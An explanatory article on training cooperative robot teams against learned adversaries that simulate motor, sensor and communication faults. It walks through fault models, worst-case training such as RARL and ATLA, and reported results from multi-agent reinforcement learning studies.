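# Training robot teams against learned adversaries that simulate failures and disturbances

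## What can fail in a team of robots, and why model a failure as an adversary?

Teams of robots do work in logistics, manufacturing, transport and farming that one machine would do slowly or not at all. Engineers often develop a team's behaviour in simulation, where motors and messages fail only if someone programs them to. Real robots break, and adversarial training is one way to prepare a team for that. Engineers train a second program, the learned adversary, alongside the robots and reward it when the team does badly. The adversary can interfere only in ways the engineers permit, such as weakening a motor or pushing a robot sideways, and the team practises doing its work despite the interference.

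A fault is a defect inside the team, such as a dead motor, while a disturbance is an influence from outside it, such as a slippery floor. The fault model is the list of faults and disturbances that training allows for, with their limits. An example of a small fault model is "at most one robot loses at most half its motor power."

### What goes wrong in a team of four

Suppose four robots share the job of carrying parcels from warehouse shelves to a loading dock. One robot can carry a light parcel, but a heavy crate takes two. A single narrow aisle leads to the dock.

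Many faults can affect robot 3. Its battery can die and stop it, a motor can wear out and slow it to half speed, or a wheel can stick and make it turn on the spot. Dust on its distance sensor may make it read two metres of free floor where there is a shelf. Its message that it has taken a parcel may get lost, so that robot 1 sets off for the same one. Disturbances include a wet floor, a gust through the dock door and a crate heavier than its label.

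Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, went through a similar list for a real swarm design, in which robots stay together by radio and move as a group towards a beacon. They considered failures of the motors, the radio, the collision sensors, the beacon sensor and the control software, as well as total failure, and traced how each would affect the group. Most were fairly mild. A robot with a dead radio wanders off and becomes a moving obstacle. A broken beacon sensor has almost no visible effect, because the other robots supply the direction. Motor failure was the serious case, because a robot that cannot drive but can still transmit remains part of the network and anchors the swarm.

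Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, later measured this anchoring on ten small physical robots, this time held together by infrared signals. They timed how long the swarm took to get clear of a failed robot, with ten runs for each kind of failure:

| What failed | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| Nothing (time to cover the same distance) | 328 s |
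| One robot, completely | 387 s |
| One robot, motors only | 879 s |
| Two robots, completely | 453 s |
| Two robots, motors only | 1279 s, with the swarm reaching the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

The times varied a lot from run to run, so the extra minute for one completely dead robot may be noise. The gap between 387 and 879 seconds is much harder to attribute to chance. A half-working robot did more damage than a dead one because its signals kept attracting the others. This is awkward for anyone writing a fault model, because the easiest fault to simulate is a robot dropping out, which was nearly harmless in this swarm.

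Faults also tend to develop gradually. O'Keeffe and Millard (2023), in *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms*, criticise earlier work for switching faults on suddenly, when robots in the field mostly fail through wear. They simulated five robots digging a tunnel and let one part at a time degrade in small random steps. Dirty sensors hardly mattered as long as one robot could still link the group to its reference point, but when all five were affected, the swarm could no longer locate itself. Worn digging tools did more harm, partly because robots that could no longer dig blocked those that could. Without maintenance, every robot with worn motors eventually drained its battery and was stranded. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) found that fixing parts before they fail worked at least as well as fixing them afterwards in almost all the cases tested.

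Some faults have no fixed form. Suppose corrupted software makes robot 3 report an aisle as clear to robot 1 and as blocked to robot 2. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, meaning that the faulty component may do anything, including send contradictory messages. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) introduced the problem, and *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave it its name, from a scenario in which loyal generals must agree on a plan although some generals are traitors. With ordinary unsigned messages, they can reliably agree only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so a team with one Byzantine robot needs at least four robots in total.

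The same idea applies to movement as well as messages. *Byzantine Resilience of Robot Gathering under Round-Robin Scheduling* (2026) defines a Byzantine robot as one that may pick its destination arbitrarily. An algorithm for bringing the working robots together counts as a solution only if it succeeds no matter which robots are faulty and what they do.

"Everything they might do" includes both accidents and sabotage, and it is practical to treat them together because teammates often cannot tell them apart. *Swarm Oracle* (2025), a design for robots that must agree on what they have observed, makes this point. A robot that has gone silent because its wheels broke looks just like one that has done so on purpose. *Swarm Oracle* also notes that malicious robots, unlike faulty ones, can coordinate and time their actions to exploit faults elsewhere. A team that prepares for arbitrary behaviour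 is therefore preparing for something worse than accidental failures.

### The warehouse as a game

To train the four robots, engineers need to state what each one decides and what counts as doing well. A robot's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it observes into an action: it sees a parcel ahead and a teammate on the left, and drives forward. Say that each delivery earns a reward of 1. The return is the total reward over a run, with later rewards usually discounted:

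$$G=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps from now and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a delivery ten steps away counts for about 0.90 of its reward and one fifty steps away for about 0.61, so the team's discounted total is higher when it delivers sooner.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several policies by trial and error in a shared environment. Training a team of four robots this way is harder than training one robot four times, because all four policies change at once. While robot 1 learns a route, the other robots may start to block it. The number of joint moves also grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot has five possible moves, the team has $5^4=625$ joint moves at every step.

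A common remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. In the simulator, the training program can use everything, including all four robots' positions and the true state of every motor, to judge each joint move. In the warehouse, each robot acts only on its own observations. This suits the study of faults because the training program can use the fact that robot 3's motor is dead, while robot 1 has to cope without knowing why its teammate hasn't reached the heavy crate.

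The mathematical framework is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which Phan, Gabor and colleagues set out in *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) for teams whose members may fail. At each step the warehouse is in some state $s$, which includes details such as the positions of robots and parcels and the loads being carried. Every robot receives its own partial observation and picks an action. The next state may be partly random, but it depends only on the current state and the robots' joint action, not on anything earlier, which is what "Markov" means. Each robot then gets a reward. If the policies of robots 2, 3 and 4 stay fixed, the policy that earns robot 1 the highest return is its best response to them.

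Who gets which reward decides what kind of game it is. If all four robots receive the same reward for each delivery, the game is cooperative. In a zero-sum game there are two sides, and whatever one gains the other loses: a delivery is worth +1 to the team and −1 to the adversary. Write $J(\pi,\nu)$ for the team's average return when the robots follow the joint policy $\pi$ and the adversary follows $\nu$. The worst-case value is then

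$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}J(\pi,\nu),$$

the highest return the team can secure whatever an adversary within the fault model does. Phan and colleagues use both kinds of game. The warehouse they would like to run is cooperative, and for training they turn it into a contest between the working robots and policies that stand in for the failed ones.

### Keeping going and getting back

Suppose two robot teams each normally make ten deliveries an hour, and their radios fail for an hour. The first team still makes seven deliveries during that hour, but its robots end up scattered and take most of the afternoon to reorganize. The second makes only three, but is back to ten an hour within minutes of the radios' return. The first team is more robust, meaning it performs better during the failure, while the second is more resilient, meaning it recovers faster afterward.

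Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) measure robustness and resilience separately in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Robustness is the average return while a fault or disturbance is acting. Resilience is the return after the fault or disturbance is removed, in a run that starts from the state it left behind. They complain, with some justification, that MARL researchers use the two words interchangeably. Phan and colleagues, for example, use "resilience" in their title, but their antagonists stay in the team for the whole run, so they measure something closer to robustness in Li and colleagues' sense.

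Li and colleagues' robustness is also an average over possible problems rather than a worst-case value, so a team can have a good average and still collapse under one particular fault. Protection against one fault does not reliably extend to others. In tests on simulated robot hands, quadrotor swarms, traffic lights and power grids, policies that withstood disturbed actions in every agent could still fail when a single agent's observations were noisy. The faults listed above are therefore worth distinguishing, since training with weak motors may not help a team with a dirty sensor.

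*Beyond Robustness*, a survey of resilient multi-robot systems by Prorok, Malencia and colleagues (2021), distinguishes robustness from resilience differently. A robust team withstands bounded, foreseen problems without changing its structure, while a resilient one copes with problems that nobody modelled, usually by reorganising itself. The four robots show robustness if they continue their usual routes at reduced speed, and resilience if robot 1 gives up its own round to relay messages for a teammate that has lost contact. This definition of resilience only partly overlaps with that of Li and colleagues, in which recovery needs no reorganisation.

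Their taxonomy sorts troubles, which they call stressors, by whether the robots' model covers them and whether they have a goal. Friction that varies within a known range is covered, so they call it stochastic, even though its value on a given day is unknown. A burst pipe that floods the aisle is out-of-distribution if the model doesn't include floods. A saboteur has a goal, as does a forklift driver who just wants to use the same aisle, while wear and wet floors have none.

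The taxonomy also sorts remedies by when they deal with the stressor. Pre-operative methods are fixed before the run, for an expected or a worst case. Intra-operative methods adjust during the run, and post-operative methods learn from the record afterwards. In this account, pre-operative methods have two weaknesses. First, they cannot, by definition, handle out-of-distribution stressors, because any disturbance the designer included is in-distribution. Second, a system prepared for five adversaries acts the same way whether five are present or none.

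Training against a learned adversary looks mostly pre-operative on these definitions. Prorok and colleagues list reinforcement learning among their post-operative examples, and the policy does learn from experience, but that experience comes from a simulator in which engineers fixed the possible faults in advance, and the flood is still not among them. The criticism that pre-operative methods always act the same way fits less well. A policy fixed by training can still change its actions in response to signs of a failure if it receives them as input, though it may not learn to.

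### Why a worn motor gets an opponent's role

Modeling a motor failure as an adversary needs some justification, because a motor has no goals. The obvious alternative is to simulate random failures during training so that the team learns to handle them.

Damaging faults can be rare, so random sampling may seldom produce them. Suppose a run with four robots lasts 600 steps and exactly one motor dies in it. There are $4\times600=2400$ combinations of robot and time step. Suppose only six are disastrous, because a robot carrying a heavy crate dies halfway down the aisle and blocks access to the dock. Random sampling hits one of those about once in 400 runs. In the other 399, a dead motor is only a nuisance, so the team learns to treat it as one, and the blocked aisle barely affects the average. With two motor failures per run, there are almost 2.9 million combinations.

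A learned adversary is rewarded for the team's losses. Once it happens to block the aisle, training makes that choice more likely, and the team soon meets a blocked aisle in run after run. When the team has learned to keep heavy crates out of the aisle unless a second robot can clear the way, blocking it no longer earns the adversary reward, and training shifts the adversary towards some other weakness. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained single simulated robots this way and described their adversary as learning to sample the hard cases.

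A second argument for modeling a failure as an adversary is coverage. If the team does acceptably against the most damaging fault in the fault model, it does at least as well against every other fault in it, and nobody needs to know how likely each one is. This guarantee is the appeal of the worst-case value and the starting point for proofs about it. But a learned adversary is trained by trial and error, so it may never find the worst fault, in which case the team has prepared only for something milder.

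Control engineers reasoned this way well before the idea was applied to neural networks. H-infinity control is a method for designing controllers when the model of the machine is wrong in unknown ways. An error in the model and a push from outside both leave the machine somewhere the model did not predict, so the designer treats the error as a disturbance. The designer assumes the most damaging disturbance of a given size rather than random noise, because modelling errors follow a pattern. For example, a robot that is heavier than its model always accelerates less than predicted.

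Written as a game, the controller chooses its input $u$ to keep the error $z$ small, and a disturber chooses $w$ to make it large:

$$\min_{u}\max_{w}\int_{0}^{\infty}\left(|z(t)|^{2}-g^{2}|w(t)|^{2}\right)dt$$

The $g^2$ term penalizes the disturber for the size of its pushes, so the disturber benefits only from pushes that cause a large error relative to their size. A smaller $g$ reduces this penalty, so the controller must be more robust. Below some value of $g$, no controller is robust enough.

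Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2001), brought this game into reinforcement learning, with an "actor" learning to control and a "disturber" learning to upset it. On a simplified pendulum problem, their program learned nearly the same solution as the H-infinity one, which can be calculated exactly. They then tried a harder task, swinging a one-kilogram pendulum up from below and balancing it. An ordinary learned controller did this in fewer swings than the robust one, but when they tripled the weight and raised the friction thirtyfold, only the robust controller could still swing the pendulum up. This was one simulated pendulum with one changed setting, so the result is more useful as an illustration than as evidence about robots in general. The approach is still in use. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (Lee and Lee, 2025) formulates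 H-infinity control as a two-player zero-sum game and applies it to a quadrotor.

In all these cases, the opponent acts on one machine from outside. Phan and colleagues instead placed it inside the team, where it replaces some of the robots.

### What planning for the worst costs

Morimoto and Doya's robust controller needed more swings when nothing was wrong. The warehouse example shows the same drawback. Under plan A the robots carry heavy loads in pairs, which is efficient until one robot fails and leaves its partner with a load it can't carry alone. Under plan B each robot carries light loads on its own. Let $p$ be the probability that one robot fails during a run, and ignore second failures. Plan A then averages $10(1-p)+2p=10-8p$ deliveries, and plan B averages $7(1-p)+5p=7-2p$.

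| | All four work | One fails | Average | Average at $p=0.1$ | Average at $p=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A (heavy loads in pairs) | 10 | 2 | $10-8p$ | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Plan B (light loads singly) | 7 | 5 | $7-2p$ | 6.8 | 5.8 |

The two plans average the same number of deliveries at $p=0.5$, and plan A averages more when $p$ is lower. Worst-case reasoning favors plan B at every value of $p$, because it assumes the adversary always breaks one robot, in which case plan B makes 5 deliveries and plan A makes 2. At $p=0.1$, choosing plan B means giving up an average of 2.4 deliveries per run to protect against a failure that happens in one run out of ten.

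Whether plan B is the better choice depends on how often the robots fail and how long the run lasts. Bjerknes and Winfield use a figure of eight hours between failures for a single robot, from a study that tracked 13 robots over two years. If four such robots fail independently, the chance that at least one fails within $t$ hours is $1-e^{-t/2}$. That is 39 per cent for a one-hour run, and it passes 50 per cent after about 83 minutes. Plan B would be the better choice on average for runs longer than that. Today's warehouse robots presumably go much longer than eight hours between failures, so runs would have to be longer before average performance alone justified plan B.

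Sometimes the operator needs a guaranteed minimum more than a high average. If the parcels are medicines and the ward needs at least four, plan B always delivers enough, but plan A delivers too few whenever a robot fails, and its three extra parcels on a good day don't make up for that. Also, when the robots are new, there is often no decent estimate of $p$.

An engineer can also let the adversary break a robot in only some of the training runs, say one in five. The team then trains for the average result at $p=0.2$, and plan A wins by 8.4 deliveries to 6.6. Choosing how often the adversary may act therefore amounts to guessing the failure rate, even if no one intended it that way. Both plans are also fixed before the run starts. A team that began with plan A and switched to light loads as soon as a robot failed could still make ten deliveries in runs without a failure and lose less in the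 others, if it noticed the failure in time.

Robustness may have drawbacks besides lost deliveries. Prorok and colleagues cite work by the control theorist John Doyle and his collaborators, who argue that maximising robustness against some problems creates fragility to others. In a simple feedback loop, for instance, suppressing errors at one range of frequencies increases them at another. Plan B protects against a failed robot but requires more separate trips through the one narrow aisle, so a wet floor there would probably disrupt plan B more than plan A. Training won't reveal this weakness if the fault model doesn't include wet floors.

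## How can a learned adversary stand in for wind, a bad sensor or a weak motor?

An adversary can prepare robots only for the faults and disturbances it can imitate, so engineers have to decide which parts of the system it can interfere with. It can push on a robot's body, alter its motor commands, falsify its sensor readings or garble its messages. Most of this work derives from robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), introduced by Pinto and colleagues in 2017, in which the adversary pushes on the robot's body.

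### Pushing on the robot's body

RARL takes the contest between controller and disturber from H-infinity control and gives each side a neural network. At every time step both players see the full state of one simulated robot. The robot's policy $\mu$ picks motor commands $a^1$, the adversary's policy $\nu$ picks forces $a^2$, and the simulator works out the next state from the two together. The game is zero-sum. The robot tries to maximise

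$$R(\mu,\nu)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t)\right]$$

and the adversary tries to minimise it, so the target of training is the worst-case value, here over all the forces that the adversary can apply.

Engineers choose where those forces act, and they can use what they know about the machine's weak points. The adversary can also have powers that the robot lacks, such as changing the friction of the floor in the middle of a run. In the five tasks that Pinto and colleagues simulated, it only pushed:

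| Simulated robot | Where the adversary pushes | Return after ordinary training | Return after RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum, a cart balancing a pole | Centre of the pole | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | Torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer, a chain of three links | Centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper, a single leg | Foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
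| Walker2D, a pair of legs | Both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

The returns are for the best policy that each method produced, tested with no adversary present.

Training alternates between the robot and the adversary. The program holds the adversary's policy fixed, runs the robot against it, and uses the results to improve the robot's policy, repeating this several times. Then it holds the robot's policy fixed and improves the adversary in the same way. This cycle repeats 100 times for the pendulum and 500 times for the other robots. A fixed adversary is part of the robot's environment, as wind would be, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the robot against it. But if the adversary never changed, the robot could learn to handle only that adversary's behavior.

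Alternating updates only approximate a solution to the game and are not guaranteed to reach the exact one. Finding the exact solution would require solving a smaller game at every step of the calculation, which is far too slow when states and actions are continuous.

The adversaries did at least learn sensible ways to disturb the cart and pole. When the cart stood still with its pole tilting, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so that the cart had to go even faster to stay under the pole and risked running off the end of its track. Pushing against the motion would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down.

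Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task, each from a different random start, because this kind of training often fails by chance. On average, RARL did better than ordinary training on all four of the harder tasks, even with no disturbance. Among the best policies from each method, RARL's runner and walker scored 7 and 8 per cent higher than their ordinary counterparts, but its swimmer and hopper scored about 1 per cent lower. Much of the benefit seems to have come from fewer bad training runs.

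The more important test changed the robot after training. The policies were trained with a pendulum mass of 4.89 and torso masses of 6.36 for HalfCheetah and 3.53 for Hopper and Walker2D, then tested on other masses without retraining. The RARL policies kept higher returns than the ordinary policies. They also did better when floor friction changed, which sharply reduced the ordinary policies' returns, and under most combinations of mass and friction on Hopper and HalfCheetah. These results appear only as curves and heat maps, so there is no single number for the size of the advantage.

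Practice against pushes can help with a heavier body because, as in H-infinity control, an error in the model acts like a push. Suppose the real robot has mass $m+\Delta m$ and the simulated one has mass $m$. Under a force $F$ the real robot accelerates at a rate $x$ given by $(m+\Delta m)x=F$, which rearranges to

$$mx=F-\Delta m\,x.$$

A simulated robot that is lighter than the real one by $\Delta m$ would move exactly like it if pushed back with a force of $\Delta m\,x$. Extra friction can similarly be represented as a force against the direction of motion. The alternative is to list every property that might differ and train on samples of each, but Pinto and colleagues considered a complete list infeasible.

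But the equivalence holds only if the adversary can push where the disturbance would act. For Hopper and Walker2D, the adversary pushed on the feet, while the test changed the mass of the torso. The robots coped with this change even though their adversary could not have reproduced it exactly. This result favors RARL, but it doesn't follow from the worst-case argument and may not hold for another robot.

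The approach began with RARL and has changed since. Later researchers moved the adversary to other parts of the robot, applied it to teams, and in some cases stopped rewarding it for the team's losses. They also had to deal with unstable training when the adversary was too strong, a problem Pinto and colleagues had already noticed.

### Interfering with motor commands

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) objected in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* that methods like RARL need control over a simulator's physics and lack theoretical guarantees. Their adversary instead interferes with the action the robot chooses, so nobody has to decide where on the robot's body it should push.

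They defined two versions. In one, the adversary sometimes takes over completely. If the robot chooses action $a$ and the adversary chooses $\bar a$, the action that the robot carries out is

$$a_{\text{done}}=\begin{cases}\bar a & \text{with probability }\alpha\\ a & \text{with probability }1-\alpha.\end{cases}$$

In the other, the adversary always has partial control:

$$a_{\text{done}}=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a.$$

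Tessler and colleagues compare the first version to a sudden shove and the second to a constant force, such as the drag of a body heavier than expected. With $\alpha=0$, both reduce to ordinary training.

The takeover and blended versions call for different behaviour from the robot. In the takeover version, only one of the two actions happens at each step, so the adversary's most harmful choice doesn't depend on what the robot picked, and the robot gains nothing by being unpredictable. In the blended version, the actions combine, so the adversary can tailor its choice to a predictable robot. Tessler and colleagues prove that the robot's best policy in this version sometimes has to be partly random.

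In simulated tasks similar to Pinto's, training against these adversaries produced policies that withstood sudden disturbances and changes of mass. Tessler and colleagues were surprised to find that these policies also outperformed ordinary ones when nothing was wrong. They suggest that the adversary acts as a regulariser, stopping the network from fitting its training experience too closely.

This is consistent with the warehouse example, in which plan B was more robust but made fewer deliveries. That example compared two plans with known results, whereas training may not find the best policy. No policy can beat the best possible one for undisturbed conditions in those conditions, so if a robustly trained policy beats an ordinarily trained one there, ordinary training must have fallen short of the best. An adversary may therefore improve normal performance when ordinary training falls short,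 but as ordinary training gets better, robustness should again come with lower normal performance.

### How large a fault can the adversary imitate?

Suppose a motor accepts commands from $-1$ to $1$, where $1$ is full force forwards, and the adversary adds $d$ to the robot's command. If robot 3 commands full force forwards and its motor is dead, it gets no force. An adversary that sets $d=-1.0$ produces the same result with a working motor, because $1.0-1.0=0$.

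Most training setups limit the adversary, for example to $d$ between $-0.3$ and $0.3$. At full command, it can then at worst reduce the robot's force to 0.7, as if the motor had lost 30 per cent of its strength. Training against this adversary may still help a team whose robot has a dead motor, even though the fault model did not include that failure.

The adversary can imitate a larger loss of motor strength when the command $a$ is smaller. A motor that has lost a fraction $\lambda$ of its strength delivers $(1-\lambda)a$, so the adversary has to add $-\lambda a$ to imitate it. With a limit of 0.3, it can do that only if $\lambda|a|\le 0.3$.

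| Robot's command | Lowest force the adversary can leave | Largest loss it can imitate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 30 per cent |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 50 per cent |
| 0.3 | 0 | 100 per cent |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | 100 per cent, or a motor running backwards |

The same adversary is therefore too weak for some faults and too strong for others. It cannot stop a motor at full power, but it can reverse a gently driven one, which wear doesn't do. A team that trains against it may learn to avoid gentle commands unnecessarily. To model only worn motors, engineers can let the adversary choose $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.3 instead of $d$. The loss is then at most 30 per cent at every command, and the motor never reverses. Some later work takes this more literal approach, simulating the damaged joint itself, and has deployed the resulting policies on hardware.

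The number 0.3 also means different things in different methods. In the blended version of Tessler and colleagues with $\alpha=0.3$, if the robot commands 1 and the adversary commands $-1$, the motor delivers $0.7-0.3=0.4$, a loss of 60 per cent rather than 30. If the adversary always commands 0 instead, it reproduces a motor that is 30 per cent weaker at every command. To imitate a dead motor when the robot commands 1, the adversary needs $\alpha=0.5$ and a command of $-1$.

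In the takeover version with $\alpha=0.3$, the adversary can switch the motor off completely, but only at random steps, on average three in ten. This imitates a loose connector fairly well but a burnt-out motor poorly, because the chance of ten dead steps in a row is $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million.

Pushes on the body are harder to convert into motor faults. A force on Hopper's foot loads the ankle, knee and hip together, so that force alone can't stand in for a failed knee motor. Robustness to an adversary is little evidence of robustness to a motor fault until someone has converted the adversary's disturbances into equivalent motor faults for that particular robot.

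### Falsifying sensor readings

A dirty sensor leaves the robot's body and motors alone, and does harm only through what the robot does in response. To imitate it, the adversary adds an error $\delta_t$ to the state that the policy receives:

$$a_t\sim\pi(\,\cdot\mid s_t+\delta_t),\qquad \|\delta_t\|\le\varepsilon.$$

The true state $s_t$ still determines the reward and what happens next. If robot 3 is one metre from a shelf and the limit $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 metres, the adversary can raise the reported distance to as much as 1.2 metres, and the robot may brake too late. With that limit, the adversary cannot imitate the dust-covered sensor from the warehouse, which showed two metres of free floor where there was a shelf.

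*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) introduces ATLA, short for alternating training with learned adversaries. Like RARL, ATLA freezes either the robot's policy or the adversary while it trains the other. This works because finding the most harmful sensor errors for a frozen policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the errors are the actions and the robot's losses are the rewards.

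Simpler attacks on sensors choose, at each step, the small error that would most lower the estimated value of the robot's current action. A learned adversary can plan ahead, feeding the robot small errors that do no harm at first but steer it towards a place where the next error does serious harm. In the ATLA experiments, policies trained against such an adversary also held up against other kinds of strong attack that appeared only at test time.

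Those experiments involved a single agent. In a team, a robot's observations include its teammates, and its teammates may also be telling it things.

### Corrupting what robots tell each other

Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, studied teams whose members learn to send each other messages, in the form of lists of numbers. The adversary controls the outgoing messages of one team member, which otherwise behaves normally. If that member meant to send $m$, the adversary produces a corruption $\delta$, and the others receive one of

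$$m^{\text{adv}}=(1-\omega)\,m+\omega\,\delta\qquad\text{or}\qquad m^{\text{adv}}=m+\delta.$$

These have the same form as a blended and an added motor command. The adversary learns to minimise the team's return plus a penalty for straying from the original message:

$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]+c\,\mathbb{E}\big[(m-m^{\text{adv}})^2\big].$$

In one test, three predators hunted six prey on a seven-by-seven grid, and a catch needed at least two predators acting at once. A trained adversary that corrupted one predator's messages cut the team's return by 40 per cent, or by 33 per cent in a variant that penalised the team for failed attempts. Before training, the adversary's corruptions were random noise and hardly reduced the return.

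This result supports the case for a learned adversary, because random corruption would not have found the weakness. But it also suggests that an accidental failure, such as a faulty radio that corrupts messages at random, might have done this team little harm.

The effect also depended on the task. At a simulated road junction, where cars had to complete their routes, the success rate fell from 99.9 to 87.2 per cent on an easy map. On a harder map it fell from 94.9 to 88.8 per cent, but results varied so much between training runs that this drop is uncertain.

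The penalty term makes sense for a saboteur who wants to avoid detection, but faults occur whether or not they are easy to detect. The most common message fault is probably a lost message, which is $\delta=-m$ in the second formula, and the penalty discourages this whenever the message is large. Engineers who adapt this method to accidents should probably drop the penalty and add lost and delayed messages to the fault model.

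As a defence, Xue and colleagues trained a filter that flags suspicious messages and tries to reconstruct the originals. The simulator supplied the correct answers during training. The filter restored most of the lost performance in the grid hunt, but it had learned to stop only one adversary. When they froze the filter and let the adversary train again, the return fell by about 30 per cent, or 20 per cent in the variant with fines.

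To fix this, they kept a growing collection of adversaries and filters. Each new adversary learns a best response to the current mix of filters, each new filter learns a best response to the current mix of adversaries, and both join the collection. A filter trained this way did better than a single filter in every task they tested, though sometimes only slightly. Average returns in the grid hunt rose from 40.7 to 41.8, and from 31.9 to 35.4 in the variant with fines.

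Robots can also lose touch without any fault in their messages. In Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the adversary leaves messages alone and attacks the team's ability to coordinate. At the start of each run the program splits the team at random into groups $G_1$ and $G_2$. The adversary then tries to make $G_1$'s observations $o$ and actions $a$ as independent as possible of what $G_2$ does. The measure is mutual information, written $I$, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

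$$I\big(o^{G_1}_{t+1};\,a^{G_2}_t\mid a^{G_1}_t,\tau_t\big)+I\big(a^{G_1}_t;\,a^{G_2}_t\mid\tau_t\big).$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the history so far. The adversary lowers the first term by blanking out the parts of each observation that reveal most about the other group. It lowers the second by sometimes replacing $G_1$'s actions with the ones least related to $G_2$'s. In the warehouse, robots 1 and 2 would be unable to see robots 3 and 4 during a run, and robot 1 would occasionally wander away from a crate that robot 3 was waiting to lift.

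The interaction-breaking adversary differs from RARL's because it doesn't try to lower the team's return. Lee and colleagues argue that adversaries that do are limited by their estimates of how bad each action is, which are poor for actions a trained team rarely takes. In their tests, such adversaries often made units move back and forth to little effect, while the interaction-breaking adversary made them retreat from their teammates.

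The tests used battles from the video game StarCraft II, with one learning agent per unit. After training, Lee and colleagues removed one randomly chosen unit and measured how often the team still won:

| Trained against | 3 units | 8 units | 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0% | 13.3% | 51.0% |
| Learned sensor errors (ATLA) | 0% | 5.2% | 65.6% |
| Coordinated attacks on actions (Wolfpack) | 0% | 25.4% | 77.1% |
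| Interaction breaking | 25.0% | 87.0% | 92.7% |

The ATLA row suggests that training against one kind of adversary may not prepare a team for every kind of problem. Practice with small sensor errors did not help the eight-unit team cope with a missing member. Li and colleagues found a similar gap between disturbed actions and noisy observations.

The gains from interaction breaking are large, but a blanked-out teammate looks much like a missing one, so the test resembled the training. When Lee and colleagues started every unit with 20 per cent less health, the eight-unit team trained with interaction breaking won 20 per cent of its battles, against 0 to 2 per cent for the other methods. The three-unit team won 1.7 per cent, the same as with no adversarial training. The eight-unit team trained against Wolfpack was still better at resisting Wolfpack, by 85.5 per cent to 79.0.

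How the adversary blocks the view also matters. When Lee and colleagues replaced the blanked parts of the observation with random noise, the eight-unit team's win rate fell from 88.4 to 78.1 per cent, although results with noise varied a lot between runs. When they used small errors calculated to mislead the team, it fell to 38.5 per cent. Noise leaves some of the information in place, so the team can keep relying on it. For robots that have to manage without their teammates, blank sensor readings seem to be better practice than misleading ones.

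### When faults fall unequally on a team

In a team, the effect of a disturbance depends on how it is divided among the robots as well as on its size. Suppose two robots push a heavy crate side by side, each with a force of 1.0, and together they lose 0.3. If each loses 0.15, the crate moves straight ahead a little more slowly. If one robot loses all 0.3, the total force is still 1.7, but the crate turns and may jam in the aisle. An adversary that weakens every robot equally will never create this problem in training, so engineers have to let it treat robots differently. They also have to decide whether the limit on its disturbances applies to each robot or to the team as a whole.

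Faults that differ from robot to robot can also interfere with learning itself. In Zhao, Peña Queralta and colleagues (2020), *Towards Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap in Collaborative Multi-Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 30 simulated robot arms each practised reaching for their own object. They pooled their experience to train one shared policy but didn't work together on the task. The researchers used no learned adversary and instead gave 5, 15 or 25 of the arms fixed or random errors of the sort that poor calibration causes.

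The errors were small in absolute terms but not compared with the task. An arm succeeded by touching the object or coming within 8 millimetres of it. A fixed error was 5 millimetres, and a variable one changed at every step between 5 and 10 millimetres. The results depended on what kind of error it was and on how much the arms differed from one another:

- With sensing errors of this size, the arms always learned to reach, though less steadily when 15 or 25 of them had variable errors.
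- With a fixed 5-millimetre error in movement, they also learned, whether it affected 5, 15 or 25 arms.
- With a fixed error of 15 millimetres on half the arms, they still learned if the error was in sensing but failed if it was in movement.
- When 25 arms each had a different fixed error, between 5 and 25 millimetres, learning failed for both sensing and movement.

Overall, movement errors did more damage than sensing errors, and variable errors more than fixed ones.

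Having more faulty arms wasn't always worse. If 25 arms share the same error, they are the majority and the policy can adapt to them. An even split is harder because the policy receives the positions of the gripper and the object but nothing that identifies a faulty arm. It has to send the same command to an arm that moves correctly and to one that always lands 15 millimetres to the side. A command halfway between the two leaves both arms 7.5 millimetres off, which uses up nearly all of the 8-millimetre tolerance. With 25 different errors, there is no sensible compromise. But this reasoning also applies to sensing errors, so it doesn't explain why the arms handled those better.

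Zhao, Peña Queralta and colleagues (2020), in *Ubiquitous Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge*, found that shared learning can be even more fragile. They had sixteen copies of a program play the video game Pong and pool their experience, and made some copies carry out the opposite of the action the policy had chosen. When one copy always did this, none of the sixteen learned. Learning also failed when one copy reversed a fifth of its actions, which is about 1 per cent of the team's actions, but survived with some instability when the copy reversed a tenth. In the game Breakout, learning failed even at a tenth.

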